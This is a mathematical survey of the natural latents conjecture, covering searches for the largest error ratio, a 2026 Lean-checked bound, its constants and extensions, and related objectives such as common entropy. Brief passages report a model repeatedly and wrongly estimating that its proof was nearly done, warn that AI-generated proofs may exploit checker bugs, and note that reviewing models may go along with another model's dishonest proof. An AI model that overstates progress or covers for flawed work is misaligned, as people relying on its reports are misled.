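The likely cause is the objective. If the theorem is true, the excess over the bound can never be positive, and it is zero whenever all the errors are zero. Gradient descent can therefore move toward tables with no errors, where rounding can make a computed error slightly negative. The program then fails when it takes the square root.

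After the failure, the model wrote a second version with more safeguards. It used plain gradient descent with momentum, a learning rate of 0.01 and a limit on the size of the gradient, and it restarted whenever an invalid number appeared. It was set to make 3 starts of 1,500 steps on tables of up to 3×3×3. It also shrank the random starting parameters by a factor of ten, which puts every start close to the uniform table, an uninformative optimum where all errors are zero and the bound holds with equality. The transcript ends with this version's code, before any output, so the only report of the result is the commenter's statement that the search found no counterexample.

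The floor of 10⁻¹⁰ would have hidden the most extreme KL counterexamples by making their probabilities of around 10⁻⁹⁰ all equal. Milder ones, such as the three-cell table at m = 10⁻⁶, would still be counterexamples with the floor in place, but the program would not report that table. Its KL error exceeds nine times the original by less than 5 × 10⁻⁷, and the program reports a counterexample only if the excess is above 10⁻⁶. A search that maximized the ratio of the error to its bound, rather than the difference, would be better at finding violations of this kind.

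As a control, the commenter later asked the model to test the refuted August theorem, once in the same conversation and once in a new one. Both times the code reported counterexamples. This suggests that such a search can detect a false theorem, but the commenter did not say whether anyone had confirmed the counterexamples at higher precision.

Lorell added his own numerical test to the post. It used random sampling and a simple gradient ascent to look for violations of the bounds with three binary variables, and found none. The case for the theorem still rests on its short proof, because neither search explored much of the space of possible tables.

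## The best latents for pairs of two- and three-valued variables

After refuting the resampling theorem, Alfred and Jeremy worked part time on the conjecture it was meant to support. For each table P[X,Y], they searched separately for the latent with the lowest stochastic total error and the latent with the lowest deterministic total error. They chose the tables themselves, so they knew the exact probabilities and didn't need samples. A table's error ratio is its lowest deterministic total error divided by its lowest stochastic total error. The conjecture fails if this ratio can grow without limit. The largest ratio they found was about 1.82.

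### Correlated fair bits

Most of the published results are for two-valued X, Y and Λ, with X and Y both fair bits. A single number δ then determines the joint probability table of X and Y. Each of the two cells where the bits agree has probability 1/4 + δ, and each of the other two has probability 1/4 − δ. The bits are independent at δ = 0 and identical at δ = 1/4. The flip probability q from earlier examples equals 1/2 − 2δ. Negative values of δ give no new cases, because swapping the labels of Y makes them positive.

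An earlier plot from November 2025 used a parameter α that runs from 0 for identical bits to 1 for independent ones. Its results match the later ones if α is the probability of a disagreeing cell divided by the probability of an agreeing cell, which is q/(1−q).

The deterministic optimum changes abruptly at around α = 0.1. The optimizer returned a copy latent for more strongly correlated bits and the constant latent for more weakly correlated ones. The copy's error is h(q), the entropy of the flip, and the constant's is ln 2 − h(q), so the exact switching point is where h(q) is half a bit, at q = 0.1100, or α = 0.124.

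The stochastic optimum changes gradually until it coincides with the deterministic one at α = 1/3. Alfred and Jeremy showed with a symbolic program that the constant latent is a local minimum of the stochastic total for every α above 1/3. The value α = 1/3 corresponds to q = 1/4, where the maximal correlation falls below 1/2.

The table gives recomputed values, in nats. The third column is the probability that the best stochastic latent equals the common value when X and Y agree. When they disagree, this latent is a fair coin flip.

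| Flip probability q | δ | Match when X = Y | Lowest stochastic total | Lowest deterministic total | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.245 | 0.999 | 0.046 | 0.056 | 1.21 |
| 0.05 | 0.225 | 0.987 | 0.138 | 0.199 | 1.44 |
| 0.11 | 0.195 | 0.949 | 0.191 | 0.347 | 1.82 |
| 0.15 | 0.175 | 0.905 | 0.195 | 0.270 | 1.39 |
| 0.20 | 0.150 | 0.811 | 0.175 | 0.193 | 1.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.500 | 0.131 | 0.131 | 1.00 |

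Alfred and Jeremy located the peak numerically, at a ratio of 1.81792 and δ = 0.194986. This corresponds to a flip probability of 0.110028, exactly where the copy and constant latents have equal totals. The deterministic total rises to a sharp corner there, since it is the smaller of two curves that cross. The stochastic total is smooth and peaks slightly further along, near q = 0.14, so the ratio peaks at the corner.

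They found it encouraging for larger tables that the two curves meet at α = 1/3, because this suggested that a latent can merge two roughly independent states without adding error. This is true for fair bits but not for all two-by-two tables. The earlier rare-event table also has a maximal correlation below 1/2, but a random latent for it has a lower total error than any function of X and Y.

### Solving for the best stochastic latent

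For a general two-by-two table, Mathematica could not minimize the total error over the four unknown probabilities that Λ = 1, one for each cell, even with the error formulas written out in full. Alfred and Jeremy therefore restricted the problem to fair bits and looked for patterns in the numerical optima.

Below δ = 1/8, all four probabilities were 0.5. Above it, the probabilities in the two disagreeing cells were still 0.5, and those in the two agreeing cells added up to one. Fixing these relationships left one unknown, r, the probability that Λ matches the common value when the bits agree. Mathematica could then solve for r, though this took some effort. The solution is a root of a degree-six polynomial whose coefficients are polynomials in δ.

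The fixed-point condition derived earlier gives the same answer in a shorter form. Let R = (1−q)r + q/2, which is the probability that Λ equals X (or, by symmetry, Y). At the optimum,

(r/(1−r))³ = (R/(1−R))⁴.

The same condition explains the fair-coin case. When the bits disagree, X and Y are equally strong evidence for opposite values of Λ, so they cancel. Multiplying out the equation gives a degree-seven polynomial. It always has the root r = 1/2, which corresponds to the uninformative latent, and dividing out that root leaves Alfred and Jeremy's polynomial.

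Solving for r alone leaves open whether changing the other three probabilities would lower the error, so Alfred and Jeremy calculated the gradient and the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, with respect to all four. They found that for all δ, the gradient is zero and the Hessian has only positive eigenvalues. Any small change to the probabilities therefore raises the error, so the latent is a local minimum.

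They believed it was also the global minimum but had not proved it. They suggested proving it by showing that every other point with zero gradient has a larger error. The proof would also have to cover latents with some probabilities equal to 0 or 1, because a minimum there need not have zero gradient. It would not cover latents with more than two values.

Yu's theorem on symmetric bits, used earlier for q ≥ 1/4, closes this gap. It gives the lowest total for each value of s = 2R − 1, which measures how closely Λ follows each bit. When q < 1/4, the power series for that total has, after its constant term I(X;Y), one or more negative coefficients followed by only positive ones. As s increases from 0, the total therefore falls to a single minimum and then rises. Setting its derivative to zero gives the equation for r and R above. The minimum lies within the range that the theorem covers, because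 the total is already rising at the end of that range. So Alfred and Jeremy's latent has the lowest stochastic total of any latent, however many values that latent takes.

This completes the proof for fair bits. The trivial latents give an upper limit on the lowest deterministic total, and the theorem gives the lowest stochastic total exactly, so only a one-dimensional maximization over q remains. The error ratio never exceeds 1.82 in this family.

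### The table with the largest ratio

Rounding the peak to q = 0.11 and r = 0.95 makes it easy to check by hand. The bits agree 89 percent of the time. When they do, Λ takes their common value with probability 0.95, and otherwise it is a fair coin flip. Then R = 0.89 × 0.95 + 0.055 = 0.9005, and the information quantities in nats are

I(X;Y) = ln 2 − h(0.11) = 0.3466

I(X,Y;Λ) = 0.89 × (ln 2 − h(0.05)) = 0.4402

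I(X;Λ) = I(Y;Λ) = ln 2 − h(0.9005) = 0.3692.

Each redundancy error is 0.4402 − 0.3692 = 0.071. The mediation error is 0.3466 + 0.4402 − 2(0.3692) = 0.049 after rounding. The total is 0.191, against 0.347 for the best deterministic latent, which gives the ratio of 1.82.

The noisy latent does well because it doesn't favor either bit's value when the two disagree. A copy of X always matches X, so the cases where the bits disagree cause all of its redundancy error. The constant latent has no redundancy error, but it also carries none of the information the bits share. The noisy latent keeps most of that information, but it is partly random. Even when both bits are known, 0.253 nats of uncertainty about Λ remain, so its deterministic total is 0.697, twice that of the copy.

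Listing every function of X and Y shows that none does better than the trivial latents. A function's errors depend only on how it groups the four cells, and there are 15 ways to group them. The table gives the errors of each grouping at the peak.

| What the latent records | Number of groupings | Sum of redundancy errors | Mediation error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (constant) | 1 | 0 | 0.347 | 0.347 |
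| X, or Y | 2 | 0.347 | 0 | 0.347 |
| Whether both bits are 1, or whether both are 0 | 2 | 0.347 | 0.006 | 0.353 |
| One bit, and the other only if the first has a certain value | 4 | 0.520 | 0 | 0.520 |
| Both bits | 1 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| The common value if they agree, otherwise "disagree" | 1 | 0.693 | 0.076 | 0.769 |
| Whether one particular disagreeing pair occurred | 2 | 0.347 | 0.480 | 0.827 |
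| Which disagreeing pair occurred, otherwise "agree" | 1 | 0.693 | 0.617 | 1.310 |
| Whether they agree | 1 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 1.386 |

Each row or column of the table whose two cells get different values of Λ adds h(q)/2 to the total redundancy error. The rows and columns link the four cells in a ring, and dividing a ring into separate groups takes at least two cuts. Every function except the constant therefore has a total redundancy error of at least h(q). A copy of one variable achieves this minimum with no mediation error.

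Three latents have nearly the same total error, but it is divided differently in each. The latent that records whether both bits are 1 has two redundancy errors of 0.173 each, so its largest error is half that of a copy or a constant. This difference matters because the conjecture limits each error separately to nε, where ε is the largest stochastic error, whereas the ratio of 1.82 compares total errors.

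The stochastic latent that minimizes the largest of the three errors has r = 0.938, which makes all three equal to 0.064. For the best function of X and Y, the largest error is 2.7 times as high. At q = 0.15 this factor is 3.2, even though the ratio of totals is only 1.39. A limit of 1.82 on the ratio of totals guarantees only that n is at most 5.5, because the stochastic latent's errors can total as much as 3ε.

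### Attempts to bound the stochastic error from below

The deterministic optimum for fair bits always equals the trivial bound, the smallest of I(X;Y), H(X|Y) and H(Y|X). This suggested trying to prove the general conjecture by showing that every stochastic latent has an error of at least 1/n times the trivial bound. A constant or copy latent would then always have at most n times the error of the best stochastic one. In the plots, tables with a high trivial bound also had high stochastic errors, so Alfred and Jeremy thought the approach was reasonable.

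They first tried a proof by contradiction, assuming that all three stochastic errors were below 1/n times the trivial bound, but found no conflict between the inequalities. The earlier example of half-identical bit strings shows that no conflict exists in general.

The approach fails for two-valued observables too. In a more general version of the rare-event table, X and Y each equal 1 with a small probability p, and both equal 1 with probability p/2. The trivial bound is then roughly ½ p ln(1/p), while the latent that records whether both are 1 has a total error of about 2p ln 2. The trivial bound is 1.3 times this error at p = 0.01 and 4.6 times at p = 10⁻⁶, and the ratio keeps growing as p shrinks, so the bound can be arbitrarily loose for rare events. Alfred and Jeremy had described it as not "extremely loose" when the bits are far from fair. This example doesn't contradict the conjecture,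 because the better latent is deterministic.

Their other attempt treated a stochastic latent as a random mixture of deterministic ones. Suppose R and S are two conditional distributions for Λ, and the mixed latent uses R with probability a and S otherwise, without recording which. Each redundancy error is convex, so

error of the mixture ≤ a · (error of R) + (1−a) · (error of S).

Alfred and Jeremy wondered whether every stochastic latent is such a mixture of deterministic latents. For finite tables it is, if the mixture may have more than two components. One can randomly choose a value of Λ for every cell in advance, with the right probabilities, and each possible set of choices is a function of X and Y. The inequality therefore gives an upper bound on a stochastic latent's errors in terms of deterministic latents' errors, but the conjecture needs a lower bound.

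Reverse Jensen inequalities, which limit the gap between the two sides, seemed a possible remedy. The results had the form

stochastic error ≥ k · (deterministic error) − c,

with k and c positive. Rearranged, this says that the error ratio is at most (1/k)(1 + c/(stochastic error)), which goes to infinity as the stochastic error approaches zero. Small errors are the case that matters most, so the inequality was no use.

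The earlier mixture of two copies of X with opposite labels shows why some such subtraction is unavoidable. Each copy has a redundancy error of H(X|Y), but the mixture is a fair coin unrelated to X and Y, so it has no redundancy error. A lower bound based only on the redundancy errors of the components must allow for this cancellation. The coin has a larger mediation error than the copies, but Alfred and Jeremy's argument did not cover mediation.

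### Searching three-by-three tables

Fair bits are a small part of the space of possible tables. Varying the probabilities of the individual bits changed the curves somewhat but did not seem to increase the largest ratio. For three-valued observables, where a table has eight free numbers, Alfred and Jeremy automated the search in two layers:

1. The outer layer proposed three-by-three tables and tried to maximize the error ratio. It used Bayesian optimization, a method for functions that are expensive to evaluate. The method fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next point to try.
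2. For each proposed table, the inner layer searched for the best stochastic latent and the best deterministic latent, and returned the ratio of their totals.

The post does not name the algorithm used for the inner searches. The automated searches took tens of hours, in addition to extensive manual work. The largest ratios clustered around 1.79, apart from a few higher ones that came from bad local minima in the inner searches.

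The search's figure of 1.79 is slightly below the 1.818 already known from two-by-two tables, although the true maximum for three-by-three tables must be at least that high. Giving the third value of each observable a probability of zero turns a three-by-three table into a two-by-two one, and a tiny positive probability changes the ratio very little. The small shortfall fits the idea that the larger tables do not have much higher ratios, but a search that missed the known peak could also have missed a higher one, particularly if that peak is narrow. Later work raised the largest known ratio to at least 1.948.

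If the inner layer's deterministic search stops too early, the numerator is too large and the table looks like a counterexample. For fair bits with q = 0.05, stopping at the constant latent instead of a copy gives a ratio of 3.6, when the true ratio is 1.44. If the stochastic search stops too early, the denominator is too large and a real counterexample can be missed. At the peak for fair bits, stalling near a copy of X gives a ratio of about 1.0 instead of 1.82.

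The outer layer searches for high ratios, so it moves toward tables where the deterministic search fails. A researcher who sees a surprisingly high ratio will check it, as Alfred and Jeremy did, discarding the false ones. When the stochastic search fails, the ratio is unremarkable, so nobody has a reason to check it, and the outer layer moves away from that table. The absence of confirmed ratios above 1.82 is therefore weaker evidence than the number of hours suggests.

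Confirming a high ratio is easier than ruling one out. Any stochastic latent with a low total is enough for the denominator. For the numerator, one can list every function of X and Y instead of relying on an optimizer. The nine cells of a three-by-three table can be grouped in 21,147 ways, which a computer can check quickly. The list covers only functions, though, and a latent with a little randomness can sometimes have a slightly lower deterministic total. For example, when Λ records whether both bits are 1, making it report 0 instead of 1 with a small enough probability reduces the mediation error by more than it increases the redundancy errors.

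Listing every grouping soon becomes impractical as tables grow. A four-by-four table has 10,480,142,147 groupings. A large computer could go through them once, but an outer search needs to do so for thousands of tables. A commenter who had written slow Python code for a related search offered to ask for time on a university supercomputer, and Alfred and Jeremy said they would be happy to help.

Numerical searches for a deterministic latent also have more local minima to get stuck in as the tables grow. Suppose every cell of the table has positive probability, and Λ records some grouping of the values of X together with some grouping of the values of Y. Changing Λ in any cell then gives it a value that is absent from the rest of that cell's row or from the rest of its column. Every such latent is therefore a strict local minimum for the same reason as the constant and copy latents, however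 large its total error. A two-by-two table has four of these latents (the constant, the two copies and the full pair), a three-by-three table has 25, and a four-by-four table has 225. Other functions can also be local minima. In the list of 15 groupings above, the four that record one bit and sometimes the other are local minima too, making eight in all.

Alfred and Jeremy considered their results "moderately strong evidence" for the conjecture. Besides the failed searches, they cited the exact case and the Jensen–Shannon version. The Jensen–Shannon version also seemed to be true, although Lorell's theorem proves only its resampling step. They had no promising approach to a general proof, but in January 2026 they suggested that an automated theorem prover might find one in the next year or two.

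## The 2026 machine-checked bound and what it guarantees an optimizer

On August 11, 2026, Lorell announced that he had proved the conjecture with the help of language models. Alfred and Jeremy had suggested seven months earlier that an automated proof might be possible. The proof is written in Lean, a language for mathematical proofs that a computer can check.

The theorem applies to every joint table of two observables with finitely many values. For each table there is a function Γ = f(X,Y) such that every latent Λ satisfies

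I(X;Y|Γ) + H(Γ|X) + H(Γ|Y) ≤ C · [ I(X;Y|Λ) + I(Λ;Y|X) + I(Λ;X|Y) ].

The left-hand side is the deterministic total error of Γ, and the bracket is the stochastic total error of Λ. The constant C is the same for all tables, so no table has an error ratio above C. Lorell's first proof had C = 1771.

Alfred and Jeremy had worried that the ratio might keep growing as X and Y take more values. The theorem rules this out, which their searches could not do because they covered only small tables.

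The 2026 bound also implies the April 2025 conjecture, which limited each error separately. If a latent's three stochastic errors are each at most ε, their total is at most 3ε, so each error of Γ is at most 3Cε. With the lowest constant announced so far, C = 96, that limit is 288ε. Wentworth and Lorell had hoped for 2ε or 3ε, and their failed 2025 proof would have given 9ε.

### What a Lean proof certifies

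A Lean file contains definitions, a theorem and its proof. Lean's kernel, which does the final checking, accepts the proof only if it derives the theorem from the definitions and the axioms in use. An author can still leave a gap with the placeholder "sorry", or declare a new axiom that assumes the difficult part. A command that lists the axioms behind a theorem reveals both. An ordinary complete proof uses at most three standard axioms, one of which is the axiom of choice.

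The kernel can't detect a mistake in the theorem's statement. If the file defines mutual information incorrectly, or the theorem includes an extra assumption, the proof may be valid but prove the wrong thing. Lean's reference manual therefore distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means. It also groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones, which might exploit a bug or change how Lean interprets the statement.

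For such proofs, the manual recommends a tool called Comparator, which it calls the "gold standard". The user writes the theorem in a trusted file. Comparator then builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, exports it, and checks that its statement and all the definitions the statement depends on match the trusted file. It also checks the axioms and runs the exported proof through the kernel again. According to Lean's documentation page *Comparator*, users can add a separately written kernel, so a false proof would have to get past both. They still have to trust the sandbox and the logic, and make sure that the trusted file states the right theorem.

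This check was done by someone who had formalized the conjecture without AI before Lorell's announcement. They wrote a short piece of connecting code that derived their own statement from Lorell's files, then ran the result through Comparator. Any error in Lorell's own definitions now matters much less, because only the human-written statement needs to be right. Another reader examined Lorell's main statement and definitions directly and thought they were correct.

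A third person asked a group of AI models to look for exploits, and the models found none. This is weaker evidence because, as a reply pointed out, a model that reads another model's dishonest proof may go along with it.

### How language models produced it

Lorell spent about a month trying different ways to use language models to formalize and prove the result. He published no prose version of the proof and said he had not studied its internals carefully. He called this both a drawback and a selling point of using Lean, whose check lets us be confident that the theorem is true even though we know little about why.

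Another person's attempt to prove the same result shows what the formal check contributed. They prompted Fable, an Anthropic model, for about two weeks, and it claimed a similar bound with a large constant. When they asked it to formalize the argument, it found and repaired flaws dozens of times, repeatedly estimating that it needed only a few more sessions. They gave up after a week of this, unsure how much of the proof was valid.

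### From 1771 to 96, and a lower bound of 1.948

A contributor later used Fable to reduce the constant to 698. Claude Opus 5, another Anthropic model, reviewed this version at a commenter's request. According to the review, a clean build succeeded with no gaps and only the three standard axioms, and the improved proof uses maximal correlation and Hölder's inequality. The review also found that the files still stated the main theorem with 1771 and gave 698 only in a separate result.

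A further contribution brought the constant down to 96. The announcement linked to the code but mentioned no independent check. Its author thought a single-digit constant was not far off, and Lorell's target was between 2 and 5. A proof with a smaller constant would probably also explain more about why the theorem is true. If the true value is about 2, a proof that reaches only 500 may rely on steps that have little to do with that reason.

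Lorell expected a value near 2 because the ratio 1.838 kept appearing in his numerical tests. One of the people working on the proof doubted that 1.838 was the maximum, and soon published code for a lower bound of 1.948. A single table with that error ratio is enough to prove the lower bound. If both bounds hold, the best possible C is between 1.948 and 96.

The lower bound is about 7 percent above the 1.82 that Alfred and Jeremy found for two-valued observables, and further above the 1.79 from their three-valued search. Although 1.82 remains the exact maximum for fair bits, the similar values from separate searches were not evidence of a general maximum. The searches either missed the table behind the new bound or, if it has more than three values per observable, didn't cover it. Separate searches can stop at the same local maximum, so a repeated value such as 1.838 is weak evidence that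 nothing higher exists.

### More than two observables

One contributor, working mainly with GPT-5.6, extended the theorem to any number of observables, with a constant that depends on that number.

The first version shows the limits of a formal check. Its author had read the definitions and was satisfied with them, but then noticed that the theorem was about weak redundancy instead of the intended strong redundancy. The kernel accepted the proof because it was valid for the statement in the file.

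This mistake would have left the intended theorem unproved. The first version did apply to strongly redundant stochastic latents, since they are also weakly redundant, but it guaranteed only a weakly redundant function. The author then added bounds for every case between weak and strong redundancy. In each case, a chosen number of observables are removed and the rest must still nearly determine the latent. The number removed ranges from one for weak redundancy to all but one for strong redundancy.

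### When the bound is informative

The constant latent or a copy always achieves the trivial bound, so the theorem adds information only if C times the stochastic total is below that bound. For two-valued observables, the trivial bound is at most 0.347 nats, so with C = 96 the stochastic total must be below 0.347/96 = 0.0036 nats. If X has k values, the trivial bound is at most ½ ln k, so the requirement is less strict for larger k.

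| Constant C | Stochastic total required, two values (nats) | Stochastic total required, ten values (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1771 | 0.00020 | 0.00065 |
| 698 | 0.00050 | 0.0016 |
| 96 | 0.0036 | 0.012 |
| 5 (not proved) | 0.069 | 0.23 |
| 2 (not proved) | 0.17 | 0.58 |

Meeting the requirement is necessary but not sufficient, because the trivial bound for a particular table can be far below its maximum. For example, if two fair bits differ with probability 0.0002, a copy of X has a total error of 0.0019 nats. The error ratio for fair bits is at most 1.82, so the best stochastic total is at least 0.001. This is well under 0.0036, but multiplying it by 96 gives a guarantee no better than 0.10, about 50 times the copy's error. For correlated fair bits, no guarantee with a constant of 1.82 or more improves on the trivial bound.

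The theorem is informative for some two-valued tables of rare events, but only when the events are extremely rare. In the earlier rare-event family, where X and Y each equal 1 with probability p, the best stochastic total is close to 2p ln 2 when p is very small. The trivial bound exceeds 96 times that total only when p is below about 10⁻¹¹⁶.

The coin of unknown bias, flipped in two batches of 1000, is a more ordinary case. The exact bias has a stochastic total of about 0.69 nats, so C = 96 guarantees a function with a deterministic total of at most 67 nats. This is uninformative because the constant latent already has a total of 2.7 nats. Doubling the batch size raises the constant latent's error by only about 0.35 nats, so each batch would need roughly 10⁵⁸ flips before the guarantee became useful. For the guarantee to be useful with batches of 1000, C would have to be below about 3.9.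 C = 2, for example, would guarantee a function with a total of at most 1.4 nats, about half that of the constant latent.

The theorem is more useful when the observables share a lot of information and also contain a lot of private noise. Suppose training produces a latent with a stochastic total of 0.1 nats for the earlier strings of 2k bits that share their first half. The theorem then guarantees a function with a total of at most 9.6 nats, which is better than the trivial bound of k bits (0.693k nats) once k reaches 14. At that length, the probability table for two strings has 2⁵⁶ cells, about 7 × 10¹⁶, far too many to search directly.

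### From the theorem to a trained latent

Wentworth and Lorell had planned a practical use for the result in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* before its proof failed. They proposed searching datasets for three variables, each of which makes the other two independent when conditioned on. Any one of the three is then a stochastic natural latent of the other two. The test only requires estimating three conditional mutual informations, so it needs no training. They would then compute the deterministic relationship among the variables.

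The 2026 theorem guarantees that such a relationship exists to within its error bound, but the proof gives no practical way to compute it. Lorell said a constructive proof would be very welcome. Listing every function of X and Y is practical only for small tables.

One shortcut to a deterministic latent is to round a trained one, replacing its distribution in each cell with the most likely value. This works well for fair bits at the peak ratio of 1.82. The best stochastic latent there is evenly split in the two cells where the bits disagree. Any way of breaking these ties gives a copy of X, a copy of Y, a record of whether both bits are 1, or a record of whether both are 0. All four have totals at or close to 0.347, the best possible for a deterministic latent.

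Rounding does much worse when the bits differ 20 percent of the time. The best stochastic latent still favors the common value, so rounding again produces one of these four functions. Each now has a total of at least 0.500 nats, while the best deterministic latent, the constant one, has a total of 0.193 nats. So the function in the theorem can be very different from the rounded version of the best stochastic latent.

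Continuing to train with the deterministic errors is no safer, because the theorem limits the error of the best function, and a search may stop at a different one. For two-bit strings that share their first bit, the shared bit has zero error, but a search that starts close enough to the constant latent will end there, with a total error of 0.693 nats. The lowest stochastic total is zero, so no multiple of it can bound the error at that point.

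The theorem also gives a lower bound on the stochastic total. If checking every function for a table shows that the best one has a total of D, then no latent of any kind has a stochastic total below D/C. For example, if the best function for a two-by-two table has a total of 0.3 nats, no latent has a stochastic total below 0.3/96, or about 0.003 nats. D must be the true minimum over functions, because a local minimum from an optimizer could be too high, which would make the lower bound wrong.

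### Why mediation cannot stay fixed

The theorem limits only the total of the three errors, so the function that replaces a stochastic latent might have most of its error in mediation, even if the stochastic latent had almost no mediation error and a moderate redundancy error. This matters if an application needs a particular one of the errors to be small. One of the people working on the proof disliked this and wanted a theorem that kept the mediation error at or below its original value and limited the increase in redundancy error.

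Claude Opus 5 found a counterexample to that version, which a commenter posted. Let X be a fair bit, and let Y differ from it with probability q. The latent uses an independent biased coin. With probability a it reveals X, and otherwise it is blank. When it reveals X, no dependence between X and Y remains, and when it is blank, all of it remains. The errors are

I(X;Y|Λ) = (1−a) · I(X;Y)

I(Λ;X|Y) = a · h(q)

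I(Λ;Y|X) = 0.

The replacement must be a function of X and Y with a mediation error of at most (1−a) · I(X;Y). The constant latent has a mediation error of I(X;Y), so it fails for every positive a. By the earlier argument about dividing the four cells into groups, every other function has a total redundancy error of at least h(q), and a copy of X reaches this minimum. The lowest redundancy error among functions that meet the condition is therefore 1/a times that of the original latent, a ratio that grows without bound as a approaches zero.

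For q = 0.1 and a = 0.01, the latent has a mediation error of 0.364 nats and a redundancy error of 0.00325 nats. Any function that matches this mediation error has a redundancy error of at least 0.325 nats, which is 100 times as large. This gap is not visible in the total error, which is 0.368 nats for the latent and only 0.325 nats for a copy of X.

The latent succeeds by time-sharing, which uses an independent coin to choose between two other latents, here the constant latent and the copy of X. Changing the coin's bias gives any combination of mediation and redundancy errors on the straight line between theirs. Functions of X and Y can't do this, because a two-by-two table has only 15 of them, apart from relabelling, and these give only a few isolated combinations of errors.

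The stricter version still fails if the replacement may contain some randomness. Lowering the constant latent's mediation error by a small amount proportional to a raises its deterministic redundancy errors by at least an amount proportional to a ln(1/a). The original latent's redundancy error is only proportional to a, so the ratio still grows without limit as a shrinks, though more slowly.

This counterexample fails if the function is allowed a little more mediation error than the latent. If the function's error may exceed the latent's by a fixed amount η, the constant latent is acceptable whenever a is at most η/I(X;Y). The ratio in this family then can't exceed I(X;Y)/η, which is about 37 for η = 0.01 and q = 0.1. If the function may instead have up to twice the latent's mediation error, the ratio can't exceed 2. The person who proposed the stricter version agreed it was false and began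 working on a weaker one.

The same comment suggested strengthening the theorem in a different way, by giving the mediation error a weight w and comparing the lowest weighted totals. The existing theorem covers w = 1 and implies a bound for any other positive weight, because changing the weight alters the comparison by at most a factor of w or 1/w, whichever is larger. With C = 96 and mediation weighted ten times as heavily as redundancy, the constant is at most 960. It is still an open question whether a single constant works for every weight.

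## Two simpler objectives: shared information and common entropy

The total error combines three conditional quantities, and two proposals use simpler objectives. One is to maximize the information that a latent of fixed entropy provides about each observable. The other is to find a low-entropy latent that makes the observables conditionally independent.

### Maximizing shared information at a fixed entropy

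Daniel C's forum post *Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable* proposes the first objective. For observables X₁, …, Xₙ, the objective is to maximize Σ I(Xᵢ;Λ) while holding the latent's entropy H(Λ) fixed. Information that several observables share counts several times in this sum, so a latent with limited entropy scores highest by storing shared information. The post argues that maximizing the sum also minimizes the mediation error and the deterministic redundancy errors.

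The redundancy half follows from H(Λ|Xᵢ) = H(Λ) − I(Xᵢ;Λ). Adding this up over the observables gives

Σ H(Λ|Xᵢ) = n H(Λ) − Σ I(Xᵢ;Λ).

At a fixed entropy, a larger sum of informations therefore always means a smaller sum of redundancy errors.

The mediation half uses the total correlation TC, the overall dependence among the observables. *Maximally Informative Hierarchical Representations* (2014) defines it as Σ H(Xᵢ) − H(X₁…Xₙ), which for two observables is I(X;Y). Conditioning every entropy on Λ turns it into the mediation error:

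mediation error = Σ H(Xᵢ|Λ) − H(X₁…Xₙ|Λ) = TC − Σ I(Xᵢ;Λ) + I(X₁…Xₙ;Λ).

If Λ is a function of the observables, the last term equals H(Λ), which is fixed, so maximizing the sum also minimizes the mediation error. If Λ contains randomness of its own, the last term falls below H(Λ), and the sum no longer determines the mediation error. For example, for the fair bits with flip probability 0.1, one latent could record whether the bits agree, and another could be an unrelated coin that lands heads 10 percent of the time. Both latents have an entropy of 0.325 nats, and neither has any information about X alone or Y alone. But the mediation error is 0.693 for the agreement latent and 0.368 for the coin.

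The proof in the post handles this by choosing a function of the observables whose entropy is exactly the fixed value, but a small table may not have such a function. The 15 functions of these two bits have only nine different entropies, so for most values of the constraint, every latent that satisfies the constraint is partly random.

We can avoid the constraint by giving the entropy a weight. For a function of the observables, adding the two halves gives a deterministic total error of

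TC + (n+1) H(Λ) − 2 Σ I(Xᵢ;Λ).

This expression is concave in the entries P[λ|x₁,…,xₙ], because entropy is concave and each mutual information is convex. A concave function reaches its lowest value at a corner of the allowed region, where every entry is 0 or 1. So at least one of the best latents is always a deterministic function of the observables, even if the search allows randomness.

The post calls the new objective "likely computationally easier" than the original conditions but reports no experiment. One plausible advantage is that each term involves Λ and a single observable, whereas the mediation error involves all the observables jointly. However, the constant and copy latents are still strict local minima, because the weighted expression is never below the deterministic total error and equals it whenever Λ is a function of the observables.

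### The range of entropies where the errors trade off

A higher entropy for Λ allows better mediation, while a lower one allows better redundancy. In a follow-up, *Maximum redund=Maximal redund, Minimum mediator=Minimal mediator, & Naturality=Shrinking regimes of tradeoffs*, Daniel C identifies two reference values for this entropy. The lower is the entropy of the largest redundant variable, the highest-entropy variable that each observable alone determines exactly. The upper is the entropy of the smallest mediator, the lowest-entropy variable conditional on which the observables are exactly independent.

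Below the lower point, a latent can include more shared information without any redundancy error, which reduces the mediation error. Above the upper point, a latent can lose entropy without any mediation error, which reduces the redundancy error. Reducing one error increases the other only between the two points. When the points coincide, an exact natural latent exists. For strings of 2k bits that share their first half, both points are at k bits, the entropy of the shared half.

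For correlated bits with a flip probability of 0.1, no feature of X except a constant is also a feature of Y, so the lower point is zero. For the upper point, Hovhannisyan and Allahverdyan (2023), in *The most likely common cause*, derive the smallest mediator of two binary variables. For this pair, their formulas give a two-valued latent. One value has probability 4/9 and occurs only when both bits are 0. Given the other value, the bits are independent and each is 1 with probability 0.9. The latent's entropy is 0.687 nats, barely below the 0.693 nats of a copy of either bit, so the trade-off covers almost the whole scale.

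The post also proves that the smallest mediator is approximately unique if some mediator is approximately a function of every other mediator. This result would be useful because a search can minimize an entropy but can't easily compare a latent with every possible mediator. The condition fails for the two bits, because copies of X and of Y both mediate, but only a constant is a function of each, and a constant doesn't mediate. In this case there are two smallest mediators, one that singles out "both 0" and one that singles out "both 1".

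If the two endpoints of the range are defined by exact conditions, an approximate natural latent can exist even when the range is large, contrary to the post's claim that one exists exactly when the range is small. For example, if the bits differ with probability 0.0001, a copy of X has a total error of only 0.001 nats, but the largest redundant variable is a constant and the range runs from zero to about 0.693 nats. The width of the range could serve as a test only if the endpoints allowed small errors.

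### LatentSearch

In information theory, the entropy of the smallest mediator is called the common entropy of X and Y. LatentSearch, an algorithm for approximating it, came from causal inference and predates the work on natural latents described above. In *Applications of Common Entropy for Causal Inference*, Kocaoglu, Shakkottai and colleagues (2020) wanted to tell whether two correlated variables influence each other or only share a hidden cause. They assumed that hidden causes tend to be simple, so a low common entropy suggests a shared cause and a high one suggests a direct influence.

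A formula for the common entropy was known only for two-valued variables. For larger tables, LatentSearch minimizes

I(X;Y|Λ) + β H(Λ),

with the table P[X,Y] known and fixed. (The paper writes Z for the latent.) The first term is the mediation error. The second penalizes all of the latent's entropy, whether or not the observables share it, and no term measures redundancy.

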